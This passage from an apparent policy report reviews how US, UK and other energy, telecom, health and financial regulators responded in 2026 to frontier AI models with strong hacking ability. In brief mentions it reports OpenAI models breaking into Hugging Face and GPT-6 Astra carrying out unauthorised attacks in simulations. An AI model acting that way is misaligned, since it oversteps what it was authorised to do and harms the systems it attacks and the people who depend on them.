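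The largest UK providers did not meet every date in the code even though they had binding duties, so a US rule would not have guaranteed faster patching either. But Ofcom knows which providers are late because it can legally demand the information, and it can investigate a provider whose answers are inadequate.

The FCC still requires operators of undersea cables to have plans for managing cyber risk, and carriers to report certain outages and leaks of customer data. On most other security questions, it offers advice rather than binding rules. On 29 January 2026 it published a notice on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The notice is mainly for small and medium-sized providers, which may have few security staff. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Best Practices for Defending Against Ransomware Attacks* (2026) lists its recommendations,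 including regular patching, backups, dividing networks into sections and checking suppliers.

Much of this advice would also help against an attacker with a Mythos-class model, although the FCC published it more than two months before Anthropic announced one. The advice is voluntary, but Davis Wright Tremaine warned that after an attack, the FCC and customers suing over stolen data might check whether a provider had followed it. An FCC warning about frontier models could create similar pressure. The FCC could not base such a warning on a general duty like section 105A, so a carrier that ignored it would risk embarrassment and lawsuits more than an FCC penalty.

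## How have energy regulators responded?

The US high-voltage grid has binding security rules, which US phone networks lack. But grid authorities' most prominent AI warning in 2026 was about data centres that suddenly stop drawing power, rather than hacking. To counter AI-assisted attacks, energy bodies relied mostly on private contacts, voluntary guidance and help for small utilities.

### Who oversees the North American grid

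The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the US high-voltage grid, but the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's technical rules, called reliability standards. NERC is a non-profit that covers the continental United States, Canada and part of Mexico. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains that FERC reviews and approves the standards NERC develops, and either body can then enforce them in the United States. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject by a set date.

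Some of these standards, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, deal with security. They require grid companies to install patches, manage suppliers, control who can enter their systems and prepare to recover from attacks.

NERC also runs the industry's information-sharing centre, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC). Four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the centre's chief executive told Congress that it serves more than 1,900 organisations and keeps staff on watch around the clock (Ball, 2025, *Testimony of Michael Ball*). Sharing is voluntary and can be anonymous. NERC keeps the centre separate from its enforcement staff so that utilities can report weaknesses without risking a fine.

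The centre can sometimes warn utilities well before the public hears of a threat. With help from the US Energy Department's laboratories, it manages a programme that looks for signs of intruders on utilities' networks. The programme began reporting on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked hacking group, in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA described the group publicly. Ball also testified that no cyberattack had yet cut off power to customers in North America.

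### The alert of 4 May 2026

NERC can send the industry three levels of alert. A Level 1 alert gives information and needs no reply. A Level 2 alert recommends actions, and a Level 3 alert lists actions that NERC considers essential. Firms must report their progress on the actions in both. Only a Level 3 alert needs approval from NERC's board, according to EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*. NERC has used alerts for cyber threats before, including the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a piece of code used in many other programs.

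The Level 3 alert of 4 May was only the third in NERC's history, an analyst told Marshall (2026) in *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. NERC sent it to the organisations that plan and operate the transmission grid. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) gave them until 11 May to acknowledge it and until 3 August to report on what they were doing. Their reports had to answer 33 questions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). NERC then had to combine the American answers into an anonymised report for FERC.

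Firms had to reply but did not have to carry out the actions, and NERC could not fine them for declining. NERC could question every recipient within three months without writing a rule, which makes this a quick way to learn about an industry. However, FERC receives a summary without names, so it cannot use it to press the firms that are furthest behind.

The alert was about electricity demand. At every moment, power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use. If a large customer disconnects without warning, voltage and frequency rise, and other equipment may shut down to prevent damage. An aluminium smelter changes its demand slowly enough for grid operators to react, but a data centre can cut its demand by hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

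In July 2024, a piece of protective equipment on the grid in Virginia failed at seven in the evening, which would normally have been a minor fault. The voltage disturbance led many data centres to switch to backup power at once, and the grid lost more than 1,000 megawatts of demand, which Marshall equates to the use of about 750,000 homes. Nobody lost power, but NERC warned that larger losses of demand could destabilise the grid. Training an AI model can also make a data centre's demand swing sharply while the centre stays connected to the grid.

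NERC wanted grid companies to collect data on how each data centre behaves and include it in their simulations. It also wanted them to test new sites before connecting them, install devices that record disturbances and make sure that control rooms could contact data centres directly. None of the seven actions is a defence against hackers. NERC (2026) had circulated a draft of the alert to FERC and trade groups on 7 April, the day of the Mythos announcement, but the timing was a coincidence. An earlier Level 2 alert, from September 2025, had shown that most firms lacked procedures for handling data centres.

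### From the alert to binding standards

NERC does not appear to have published a summary of the August replies. On 22 July, before the replies were due, 3,800 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid in Northern Virginia. It was the largest such event in the history of PJM, which operates the grid there and in all or part of a dozen other states (Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). In May, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, had told Marshall that better communication had "greatly reduced" these events in Virginia.

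The promised standards moved quickly by the grid's usual measure:

| Date in 2026 | Step towards binding standards for data centres |
|---|---|
| 18 March | A NERC committee authorises work on the first standard |
| 16 July | FERC orders NERC to submit standards by 31 December |
| 18 September | Public comment closes on three draft standards |
| October | The drafts pass NERC's final industry ballot |
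| November | NERC submits its proposals to FERC |
| 1 March 2027 | NERC's plan for a second phase of standards is due |

NERC (2026) published three draft standards covering the connection and simulation of data centres, the data they share during operation, and the coordination of their protective equipment with the grid's. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. In May, NERC had still planned to register sites of 20 megawatts or more. NERC's standards will not be binding until FERC approves them. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reported on 2 December that PJM had also sent FERC a proposal.

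### Help against AI-assisted hacking

Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by towns and other public bodies, told S&P Global (2026) that federal officials had encouraged utility executives and AI developers to discuss what frontier models meant for the sector. An industry official said this contact came when Anthropic, OpenAI and others seemed about to release such models. Utilities may therefore have heard from the government as early as the banks did, but neither account gives a date, a list of companies or the advice they received.

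E-ISAC would be the natural channel for a more detailed warning. It can send a bulletin or hold an industry-wide call within hours of a major event, but most of its products are posted to a portal open only to members and partners. No public E-ISAC bulletin on Mythos Preview has been found, but this is weak evidence about what utilities knew, because a useful bulletin might well have been confidential. California's cyber centre, Cal-CSIC, published a bulletin on the model in April. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026) explained to organisations in every sector how Project Glasswing worked and reported that unauthorised users had accessed the model through an outside supplier.

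The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share signs of an attack with each other or with federal agencies. It was due to expire in December 2026, and electric utilities joined other industries in urging Congress to renew it (Geller (2026), in *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Without that protection, a utility's lawyers might delay a warning while they consider whether it could lead to a lawsuit.

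The Energy Department's cyber office launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed on 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement. The testbed evaluates AI models that help utilities run and plan the grid (DOE, 2026). It could therefore show whether a utility's own AI tool is reliable, which is a different problem from an outsider using AI to break in. The department also pays for a programme in which the public power association assesses local utilities' defences, covering both office computers and the systems that control equipment. The association extended the application deadline from June to the end of July so more utilities could take part.

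In July, the White House added the Gold Eagle clearing house, a general channel for warnings and repairs. The executive order behind it also told agencies to help local utilities obtain AI security tools. Small utilities need this help because they have few specialists of their own. Denaburg, who manages cybersecurity programmes at the public power association, has warned its members about models that combine minor flaws, but a utility with one security employee may not have time to look for such combinations.

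NERC gave its most specific security advice on 4 May, in a voluntary guideline released alongside the alert. The guideline recommends that data centres and other large power users separate their networks, encrypt messages to grid operators, restrict remote access, test their defences and plan with utilities for incidents.

AI companies also approached utilities directly. OpenAI's talks with power companies began on 20 July, the day before it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Mak (2026), in *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*. In September, chief executive Sam Altman described OpenAI's safeguards to executives from companies including Duke Energy and Exelon, and offered them its security services. Utilities can learn a lot about a model from its developer, but Altman was also selling a service, so they would need independent advice on whether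 to buy it.

In Britain, Ofgem and the government's energy department share responsibility for power companies' cybersecurity. Under existing law, Ofgem could send the companies a letter like Ofcom's, but it is unclear whether Ofgem or any other European energy regulator has sent one.

### Why old control systems are slow to patch

The Internet Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, says one of the leading AI threats is that governments could use frontier models to find flaws in industrial and grid software. That software runs the control systems that open valves, adjust turbines and switch power lines on and off. AISI's simulated power plant, which a version of Mythos Preview first disrupted this spring, imitates this kind of equipment.

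A power station may have to stop a turbine before restarting the computer that controls it, whereas a bank can usually restart a web server at night while other servers take over its work. Power station operators therefore tend to install patches that need a restart during planned maintenance, often in spring or autumn, when demand for electricity is low. A patch that comes out just after the maintenance ends may have to wait months.

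The equipment is also old. Utilities expect it to last for decades, and some devices run software that the manufacturer no longer supports and may never patch. When a patch does arrive, the manufacturer usually has to confirm that it works with the rest of the control system, because even a small delay in a signal can matter. Utilities seldom have a spare power station on which to test it. If the patch disables a relay, a device that disconnects a faulty line, the utility could cause the damage it was trying to prevent. Some devices are in unstaffed substations, and a technician may have to drive to each one.

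The binding rules allow for slow patching. The CIP standard on system security gives a utility 35 days to assess a new patch, then another 35 days to install it or write a plan to reduce the risk. If a manufacturer released a patch on 1 March, the utility could assess it by 5 April and, on 10 May, adopt a plan to install it during maintenance in October. The utility would comply with the rule even though the flaw stayed open for seven months. These deadlines apply only to systems whose failure would have a medium or high impact on the grid. NERC concluded in January 2026 that most of the technology used to generate, transmit and balance power now falls outside those categories.

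In POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), the manufacturer Siemens Energy says that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes, while utilities take months to recover. Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in the subject, and the 15 minutes cannot cover a whole attack on a power station, because an intruder must usually get through the office network before reaching the controls.

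Utilities have other ways to protect equipment they cannot patch. They can cut its connections to the office network, allow remote access only while a supplier is working on it, and watch for unusual commands. They can also keep the ability to run it by hand. When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, staff restored it within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches themselves.

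All of this costs money, and utilities have less freedom than banks to spend it. Regulators, often state commissions, decide which costs many utilities may recover from customers, and Mak reports that this can limit the utilities' investment in technology. If a commission agreed in advance to let utilities recover the cost of replacing unsupported control systems, that could reduce the danger more than another letter about patching.

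### The argument for faster rules

Before FERC's June 2026 decisions, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, urged the commission to take binding action. IFP (2026) argued that enforceable duties for data centres were unlikely before 2028, because FERC would have to review NERC's standards and companies would then have time to comply. But attackers might have models like Mythos Preview within months, it argued, because openly available models were only months behind the best ones.

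IFP estimated that AI's hacking ability doubles about every five months. At that rate, the 20 months from May 2026 to January 2028 would bring four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase. AISI's similar estimate measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, so a sixteenfold increase would not mean sixteen times as much damage. In October, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported new research that also pointed to growing ability against power and water systems in particular.

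The think tank was mainly concerned that someone could deliberately cause the kind of event NERC's alert described. An attacker who took over the software that schedules work in a large data centre could repeatedly start and stop huge computing jobs, making demand swing faster than power stations could follow. A rule against accidental disconnection would not prevent this, because the data centre would stay connected throughout.

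NERC's first set of standards did not cover the danger. IFP found no mention of cyber or physical security in the drafting team's priorities for 2026. Only ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, raised the CIP standards directly during the consultation, and it suggested leaving them for the second phase.

IFP proposed two remedies. FERC would offer faster grid connections to data centres that secured the systems that affect the grid and agreed to reduce their demand when power was short. FERC would also order NERC to include security in the standards due by 31 December. The first remedy is a good incentive because developers want faster connections most. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, had requests for about 70,000 megawatts of new connections, nearly three times the highest demand it had ever served. A developer in that queue might accept strict security checks to save a year.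 However, the security condition would not cover existing data centres, power stations or substations.

In June, FERC instead sent separate orders to six regional grid operators, giving them 60 days to justify their connection terms or propose changes. It explained that a single national solution would not suit them all. T&D World's *FERC Orders “Aggressive Targeted Action” to Speed Power to Support Data Centers* lists the five subjects that the orders cover, which include cost sharing and services for flexible customers but not cybersecurity. FERC's July order to NERC does not mention cybersecurity either. It set the year-end deadline because the commissioners wanted more certainty than a voluntary timetable provides.

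NERC has not publicly answered IFP's argument about security. Its closest response was about speed, when it said after the July order that it was "acting with urgency" on data centres, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). Coe, speaking for public utilities, agreed that AI had shortened the time available and said patches and other remedies would have to come just as quickly. He described this as joint work for industry and government and did not call for new rules.

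NERC had a reasonable case for dealing with accidents first. Data centres had already disconnected in large numbers, while no cyberattack was known to have caused a power cut in North America. Adding security to the first standards might also have delayed them, and utilities were waiting for them. Security rules can take a long time. NERC submitted a revised CIP standard in December 2024, and FERC's notice about it appeared in the Federal Register 15 months later (FERC, 2026).

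But slow rulemaking is also a reason to start early. Developers are building data centres now, and separating networks during construction is usually cheaper than rebuilding them later. FERC could have kept security out of the first phase and still given NERC a date for it. The obvious next place to set that date is the plan for the second phase, due on 1 March 2027.

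## How have health regulators responded?

Health authorities have to decide how to protect hospitals and medical devices from hackers who use AI, and how to judge AI products that help diagnose or treat patients. Claude Mythos Preview made the threat from hackers more urgent, but the US and British device regulators published much more in 2026 about AI as a medical product.

### Voluntary goals for American hospitals

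Each critical industry in the United States has a lead federal agency that helps it prepare for threats. For healthcare this is the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) coordinates the work. ASPR also prepares for pandemics and natural disasters. ASPR works mainly through advice and industry groups because it does not examine hospitals' defences the way the OCC examines a bank's.

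In an October 2026 statement on AI and cybersecurity, ASPR (2026) warned that every new connected system, and every model that handles patient data, gives attackers another way in. It recommended two guides from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry advisory body.

One guide covers AI inside suppliers' products. A hospital's records system may contain a language tool from a subcontractor that the hospital has never heard of. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Guide for Third-Party A.I. Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that many healthcare organisations have incomplete lists of their suppliers, and that suppliers often fail to report risks such as leaks of training data. The council published the guide on 15 April, eight days after the Mythos announcement, so most of the guide was almost certainly written before the announcement. The other guide,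 on how an organisation should govern its AI systems, was due by the end of June, according to the council's *HSCC Cyber Working Group Q1 2026 Progress Report* (2026).

Both guides help a hospital control the AI it uses, but a hospital that uses no AI can still be attacked by someone who does. ASPR relied on its existing cybersecurity performance goals to address that danger. The goals include requiring a second proof of identity at login, listing equipment, patching promptly and planning for incidents. They are sensible against any attacker, but they are voluntary. ASPR offers a questionnaire that hospitals can use to compare themselves with the goals. Hospitals have binding duties to protect patient data under HIPAA, a US privacy law, but ASPR's statement added nothing enforceable to those duties.

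### Who warned hospitals between April and June?

HHS, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) appear to have issued no public alert about Mythos Preview in these three months. The evidence on the FDA is incomplete. Its *Cybersecurity* page lists no alerts after January 2025, but it also omits guidance that the agency issued in February 2026.

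The FDA's alerts nearly always concern a particular product or piece of software. The January 2025 alert, for instance, covered flaws in two brands of patient monitor. A model that improves hackers' skills in general does not fit this format, because there is no single device to repair or withdraw. On 22 April the FDA did publicise a discussion paper, *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026), on analysing cyber risks to devices as technology changes. The paper thanks device makers, hospitals and consultants for their contributions, so the work probably began well before Mythos Preview.

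Health-ISAC, the health industry's information-sharing centre, gave the most direct warning. Its 12 May bulletin, *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), written with the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, warned that the Mythos model let non-experts carry out complex attacks. Health-ISAC expected similar tools to spread across the internet by the middle or end of the year, and Chinese companies to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It cleared the bulletin for unrestricted sharing, so non-member hospitals could read it too.

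In England, the main warnings came from NHS England, which oversees public hospitals. On 4 June its chief executive, Jim Mackey, told the board that the risk had "changed really dramatically", according to MiP's *NHS job cuts a risk to cybersecurity*. MiP, a union for health service managers, reports that a risk assessment published that day raised the cyber risk to the highest possible level. This change was smaller than it sounds, because NHS England (2025) had already given widespread, catastrophic cyberattacks the maximum score of 25 on its strategic risk register in December. HTN's *NHSE board places cyber at higher risk* (2026) reports that the board also ranked a cyber incident above a pandemic on the organisation's own registers.

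Six days later, Tom Wechsler, who runs cybersecurity for NHS England and the health department, wrote to the chairs and chief executives of NHS organisations (Wechsler, 2026, *Board and executive assurance*). He recommended that each organisation make one executive responsible for cybersecurity and give its board a yearly report on tested recovery plans. He attributed the growing threat to "geopolitical events and technology developments" and did not mention AI. The letter has more force than ASPR's statement because it refers to a security standard that NHS England expects every frontline organisation to meet. The next reports against that standard were due at the end of June, and NHS England promised stricter policies from September.

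| Date in 2026 | Issuer | What it issued | Link to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Health Sector Coordinating Council | Guide to AI in suppliers' products | Covers hospitals' own AI |
| 22 April | FDA | Notice of a paper on device security | Covers changing technology in general |
| 29 April | NHS England | Instruction to make its software code private | Names Mythos |
| 12 May | Health-ISAC | Threat bulletin | Entirely about Mythos |
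| 4 June | NHS England | Risk assessment and board discussion | A board member names Mythos |
| 10 June | NHS England | Letter to boards of NHS organisations | Mentions "technology developments" |

Device makers had duties despite the MHRA's silence. Under rules in force since June 2025, they are expected to do more to detect, investigate and report incidents, including software flaws that endanger patients, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The MHRA had also announced new guidance on the security of device software in December 2024.

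### NHS England hides its code

NHS England used to publish much of its software as open source, so that other organisations could inspect and reuse it. On 29 April it told staff to make all code private by 11 May unless its engineering board approved an exception. The guidance, seen by Digital Health News, named Mythos as an example of a model that could read large amounts of code and draw conclusions from it (*NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, 2026). NHS England described the restriction as temporary.

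The order came after researchers with access to Mythos privately warned NHS England that the model could find serious flaws in open-source software used across the health service, according to a Health Service Journal report summarised by Patient Safety Learning. One of those researchers, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, said that hiding the code "will not improve security".

The criticism is persuasive. If the flaws are in widely used open-source programs, attackers can still download those programs from their makers. Anyone could also have copied NHS England's own code before 11 May. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at the health service's digital unit, added in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that neither AISI nor the NCSC had recommended closing the code.

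NHS England had some reason to act, since its code might reveal which components its systems use and how staff have configured them. A short closure would have given it time to look for such details. Saif Abed, a security adviser, called the closure a sensible temporary step and wanted NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to reduce it.

### Why hospitals can't patch like banks

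British banks were advised to fix serious flaws in days or even hours. Hospitals can aim for similar speed on their websites and staff laptops, but many of their most important computers are inside medical devices. Denise Anderson, who heads Health-ISAC, wants hospitals to patch faster and to plan how to take devices out of use for patching. In Health-ISAC's *Mythos-Like AI Tools Raising Healthcare Cyber Stakes*, she calls outside suppliers and old systems the biggest risk.

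The FDA says in a fact sheet that hospitals can update and patch their devices. But they usually have to wait for the manufacturer to write the patch and check that the device still works safely, which can take a long time. For example, a research firm discovered flaws in a line of implanted pacemakers in 2016, and the manufacturer released an update to address them in August 2017, according to the FDA.

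Software updates cannot fix some old devices. In 2021, Fresenius Kabi found that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, needed new hardware to fix a set of flaws. In 2019, the FDA advised patients with certain Medtronic insulin pumps to replace them. A US law that took effect in March 2023 strengthened the security requirements for new connected devices, and manufacturers now have to plan for flaws that emerge after sale, as 24x7's *FDA updates medical device cybersecurity guidance* explains. But for years, hospitals will keep using equipment they bought before the law took effect.

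Patching can also interrupt care. Suppose a hospital has 400 infusion pumps that a technician must update by hand, at 30 minutes each. The work would take one full-time technician about five weeks, and the hospital cannot collect all the pumps at once because patients are attached to them. If the hospital rushes a patch that contains a mistake, a pump could deliver the wrong dose and injure a patient, which is worse than the website outage a bank would risk.

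Tight budgets make all of this harder. Unlike a large bank, a rural hospital may have only one or two people to manage all its technology. In May, the Health Sector Coordinating Council started a separate effort to build up cybersecurity staff, especially for rural providers with few resources. In March, an NHS England committee had warned that voluntary redundancies were drawing scarce specialists away from cybersecurity work, according to MiP.

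A hospital that cannot patch a device can disconnect it from the internet or put it on a separate part of the network. In August, the American Hospital Association recommended this for a type of Siemens controller that runs equipment such as air conditioning and door locks, according to HFMA, an association for hospital finance staff. US agencies had warned that attackers were searching for poorly protected controllers of this type. NHS England's letter similarly allows an organisation to miss its own repair deadline for any flaw if a manager formally approves the exception, sets an end date and adds other protection in the meantime. This suits hospitals better than a fixed number of days, provided that somebody checks that the exceptions end.

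Hospitals should probably protect their ordinary networks before worrying about pacemakers. The FDA knew of no injuries or deaths from the device flaws described in its alerts, and of no deliberate attack on a particular device in clinical use. Disruptions to whole hospitals are more common. HFMA reports that in 2026, AnMed in South Carolina and JPS Health in Texas both had to use downtime procedures and divert patients.

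During an outage, a hospital can divert patients only if neighbouring hospitals are open. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC, an information-sharing centre, says in its *Mythos and Like AI Tools Raise Stakes for Healthcare Cyber* that his main concern is rapid, coordinated outages across a large area, which would remove that option. In June, the American Hospital Association urged hospitals to prepare to treat patients through long outages, according to Periop Leader (2026).

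### A private group writes the playbooks

On 12 August the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that sets voluntary standards, announced a working group on the cyber risks of frontier models. *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the group has nearly 100 members from hospitals, insurers and industry and meets every two weeks. The group plans to publish a tool for assessing AI-related cyber risk, along with playbooks on defensive and offensive security, by the end of 2026. CHAI said that Mythos and Fable had "fundamentally changed" the threat to healthcare and had prompted it to create the group.

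The group fills part of a gap, because neither guide that ASPR recommended is mainly about attackers with frontier models. A hospital could use a playbook that explains, for instance, which systems to disconnect first when a flaw has no patch. But the Health Sector Coordinating Council had been preparing its own playbook on AI and cyber defence since at least April, so hospitals may end up with two overlapping sets of advice.

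CHAI also lacks a regulator's powers, so it cannot require a manufacturer to speed up a patch or make hospitals report how long flaws in their systems go unpatched. It is working more slowly than Japan's financial working group, which produced its short-term measures in May. CHAI's members planned to finish almost nine months after the Mythos announcement. HHS could have asked the same experts for two pages of urgent advice in the spring and left the full playbook for later.

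### Generative AI as a medical device

The FDA's largest AI project of 2026 dealt mainly with medical devices rather than hacking. On 18 August the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as a program that reads a patient's symptoms and writes advice. The FDA regulates only some of the AI in healthcare, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains, and the discussion paper leaves open exactly which generative tools count as devices.

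According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the paper contains 26 questions and starts from two scales for sorting products by risk. One scale measures how much the software does by itself, from providing information to acting without supervision. The other measures how much harm a wrong output could cause. A program that summarises a patient's notes for a doctor would be low on the first scale, and one that adjusted insulin doses by itself would be high on both.

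The FDA suggests assessing these products partly the way medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. Assessment would start with standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour, then move to more realistic trials such as "shadow deployment", in which the product processes real cases but its answers do not affect anyone's care. After release, the manufacturer might repeat the tests periodically and have clinicians review a sample of the product's outputs.

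The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. One argument for this is that trials can miss rare mistakes. If a program makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 2,000, a 500-patient trial has about a 78% chance of missing it. But monitoring finds such mistakes only after patients have been exposed to them, so the exchange makes most sense for products whose errors a doctor would catch. Lenz doubts that the FDA will accept it readily, since the agency has been reluctant to do so for other devices.

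The FDA was responding to the general spread of generative AI and had begun long before Mythos Preview. Its discussion paper grew out of advisory committee meetings in November 2024 and November 2025, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency had also asked the public in September 2025 how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, according to Malek's *FDA seeks input on real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices*.

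Formal policy is still some way off. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance and does not consider whether the agency would need new legal powers. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for the year to September 2027 include drafting guidance on generative AI and finalising its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance came years later.

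This pace is more defensible for medical devices than for warnings about hackers, where it would be dangerous. A manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission before it can sell a risky new device, so the agency can refuse an unsafe product while it is still writing its policy.

### Who is accountable for a wrong answer?

Suppose a hospital buys a program that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. The manufacturer built it on a general model from an AI company. The AI company updates the model, the program starts to rank patients with chest pain too low, and a busy nurse follows its ranking. The hospital, the manufacturer, the AI company and the nurse have all contributed to the mistake.

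The FDA's paper places the main duty on the manufacturer, which has to evaluate the finished device. The AI company could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about its model, and manufacturers could cite that file with the company's permission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not mean the model is approved for any medical use, and that the manufacturer would still have to prove that its device is safe.

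That division is clear, but a manufacturer cannot test an update it does not know about. The FDA therefore asks what contracts or technical controls would help manufacturers detect and respond to changes. Manufacturers may also need a plan for losing the model altogether. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June because of the US export-control order, any product that relied on it would have stopped working unless its manufacturer had a tested substitute ready.

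The FDA also asks how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should share the work of monitoring, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent hundreds of comments on the FDA's paper. Monitoring costs money and can create legal liability, so manufacturers and hospitals each have a reason to want the other to do more of it. Neither can do it alone, because the manufacturer can compare results from many hospitals, but only the hospital sees what happened to the patient afterwards.

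Britain is closer to a decision. A national commission, hosted by the MHRA, collected 761 responses on AI in healthcare between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 73% disagreed that the current rules were sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such a call are more likely than others to want change, so the figure is a poor guide to wider opinion. The findings also emphasised shared accountability, the same issue the FDA is trying to resolve.

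In September the commission recommended stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October, as National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* reported. The MHRA will continue its AI Airlock, a programme in which it works through regulatory problems with makers of real AI products. The health department is funding the programme with £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

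## How did regulators learn of new capabilities, and how fast did they pass warnings on?

Sector regulators learned of Mythos Preview from AI developers, AISI, cyber agencies, the press and, in a few cases, their own use of the model. Their response times varied widely. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve met bank chiefs on the day of the announcement, while the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, sent its letter 146 days later.

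### Who heard first

Developers learn of new capabilities first and can brief governments privately. Bessent and Powell held their meeting on 7 April itself, so someone had probably told them about the model beforehand, though neither has said who or when. US energy officials also seem to have had early notice, since they encouraged utilities to talk to AI developers when new releases looked close.

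This channel became more formal over the summer. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that by early July, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of AISI, review their models. Officials were pressing Meta to do the same. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June, it told the US government who they were. National officials in Washington therefore tend to hear of new capabilities first, while bank supervisors abroad and US state regulators depend on others to pass the news on.

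AISI published its first test results on Mythos Preview on 13 April, six days after the announcement, and its results on GPT-5.5 a week after that model went on sale. AISI's findings gave Ofcom, the telecom regulator, an independent basis for its warning without access to the model, and Ofcom's Natalie Black cited them in her letters of 21 April.

AISI is not always that quick. It reported in September on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations, but did not publish the model's results on AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, until 1 December. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier company network and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A regulator that waited for this result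 before writing to firms would have lost at least two months. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the European Commission plans to set up its own capacity for such evaluations in 2027. Until then, EU regulators will depend heavily on tests done elsewhere.

Cyber agencies connect AI specialists with the industries. Britain's NCSC advised AISI on its harder ranges and belongs to CMORG, so the largest British banks could question the NCSC about Mythos on 22 April. Public warnings from cyber agencies reach every industry but can take longer. The Five Eyes agencies issued theirs 76 days after the Mythos announcement. In December the NCSC issued another warning to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Because these warnings are general, a hospital or power company has to work out for itself what to do about equipment it cannot patch.

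Those outside these circles often heard first from the press. Small banks could read about the Washington meeting on 9 April, weeks before most regulators wrote to firms, though the news reports contained only general advice.

### Which banks and supervisors could test Mythos?

A bank learns most from running the model on its own systems, because the results concern its own weaknesses. At first, JPMorgan was the only bank that could do this. S&P Global (2026) reported that executives of Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon confirmed on their spring earnings calls that their banks had since gained access. A source told S&P Global that eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May, a month after the announcement. At the end of May, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said that British banks had not yet arranged access either.

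Some European banks relied on their suppliers instead. ING, the largest Dutch bank, was working with technology companies that had the model, and the Swiss bank UBS was in a similar position. This partly protects a bank. If Microsoft uses Mythos Preview to find and fix a flaw in Windows, ING receives the patch like any other customer. But ING may run a mortgage program that its own staff wrote 20 years ago, and no supplier will search it for flaws.

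The OCC was reportedly running its own trial of Mythos by 20 May, but the press accounts describe no similar trial by a European bank supervisor that spring. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve said on 1 May that regulators would keep considering their approach "as we learn more about this tool", and that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access.

Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, since every additional user is another way for a dangerous model to leak. Unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos Preview through an outside supplier in April. But this meant the first defenders with access were mostly American, although their banks share payment systems and software with banks everywhere. Bailey argued that the spillovers from this kind of risk were too big for a "single sort of national approach".

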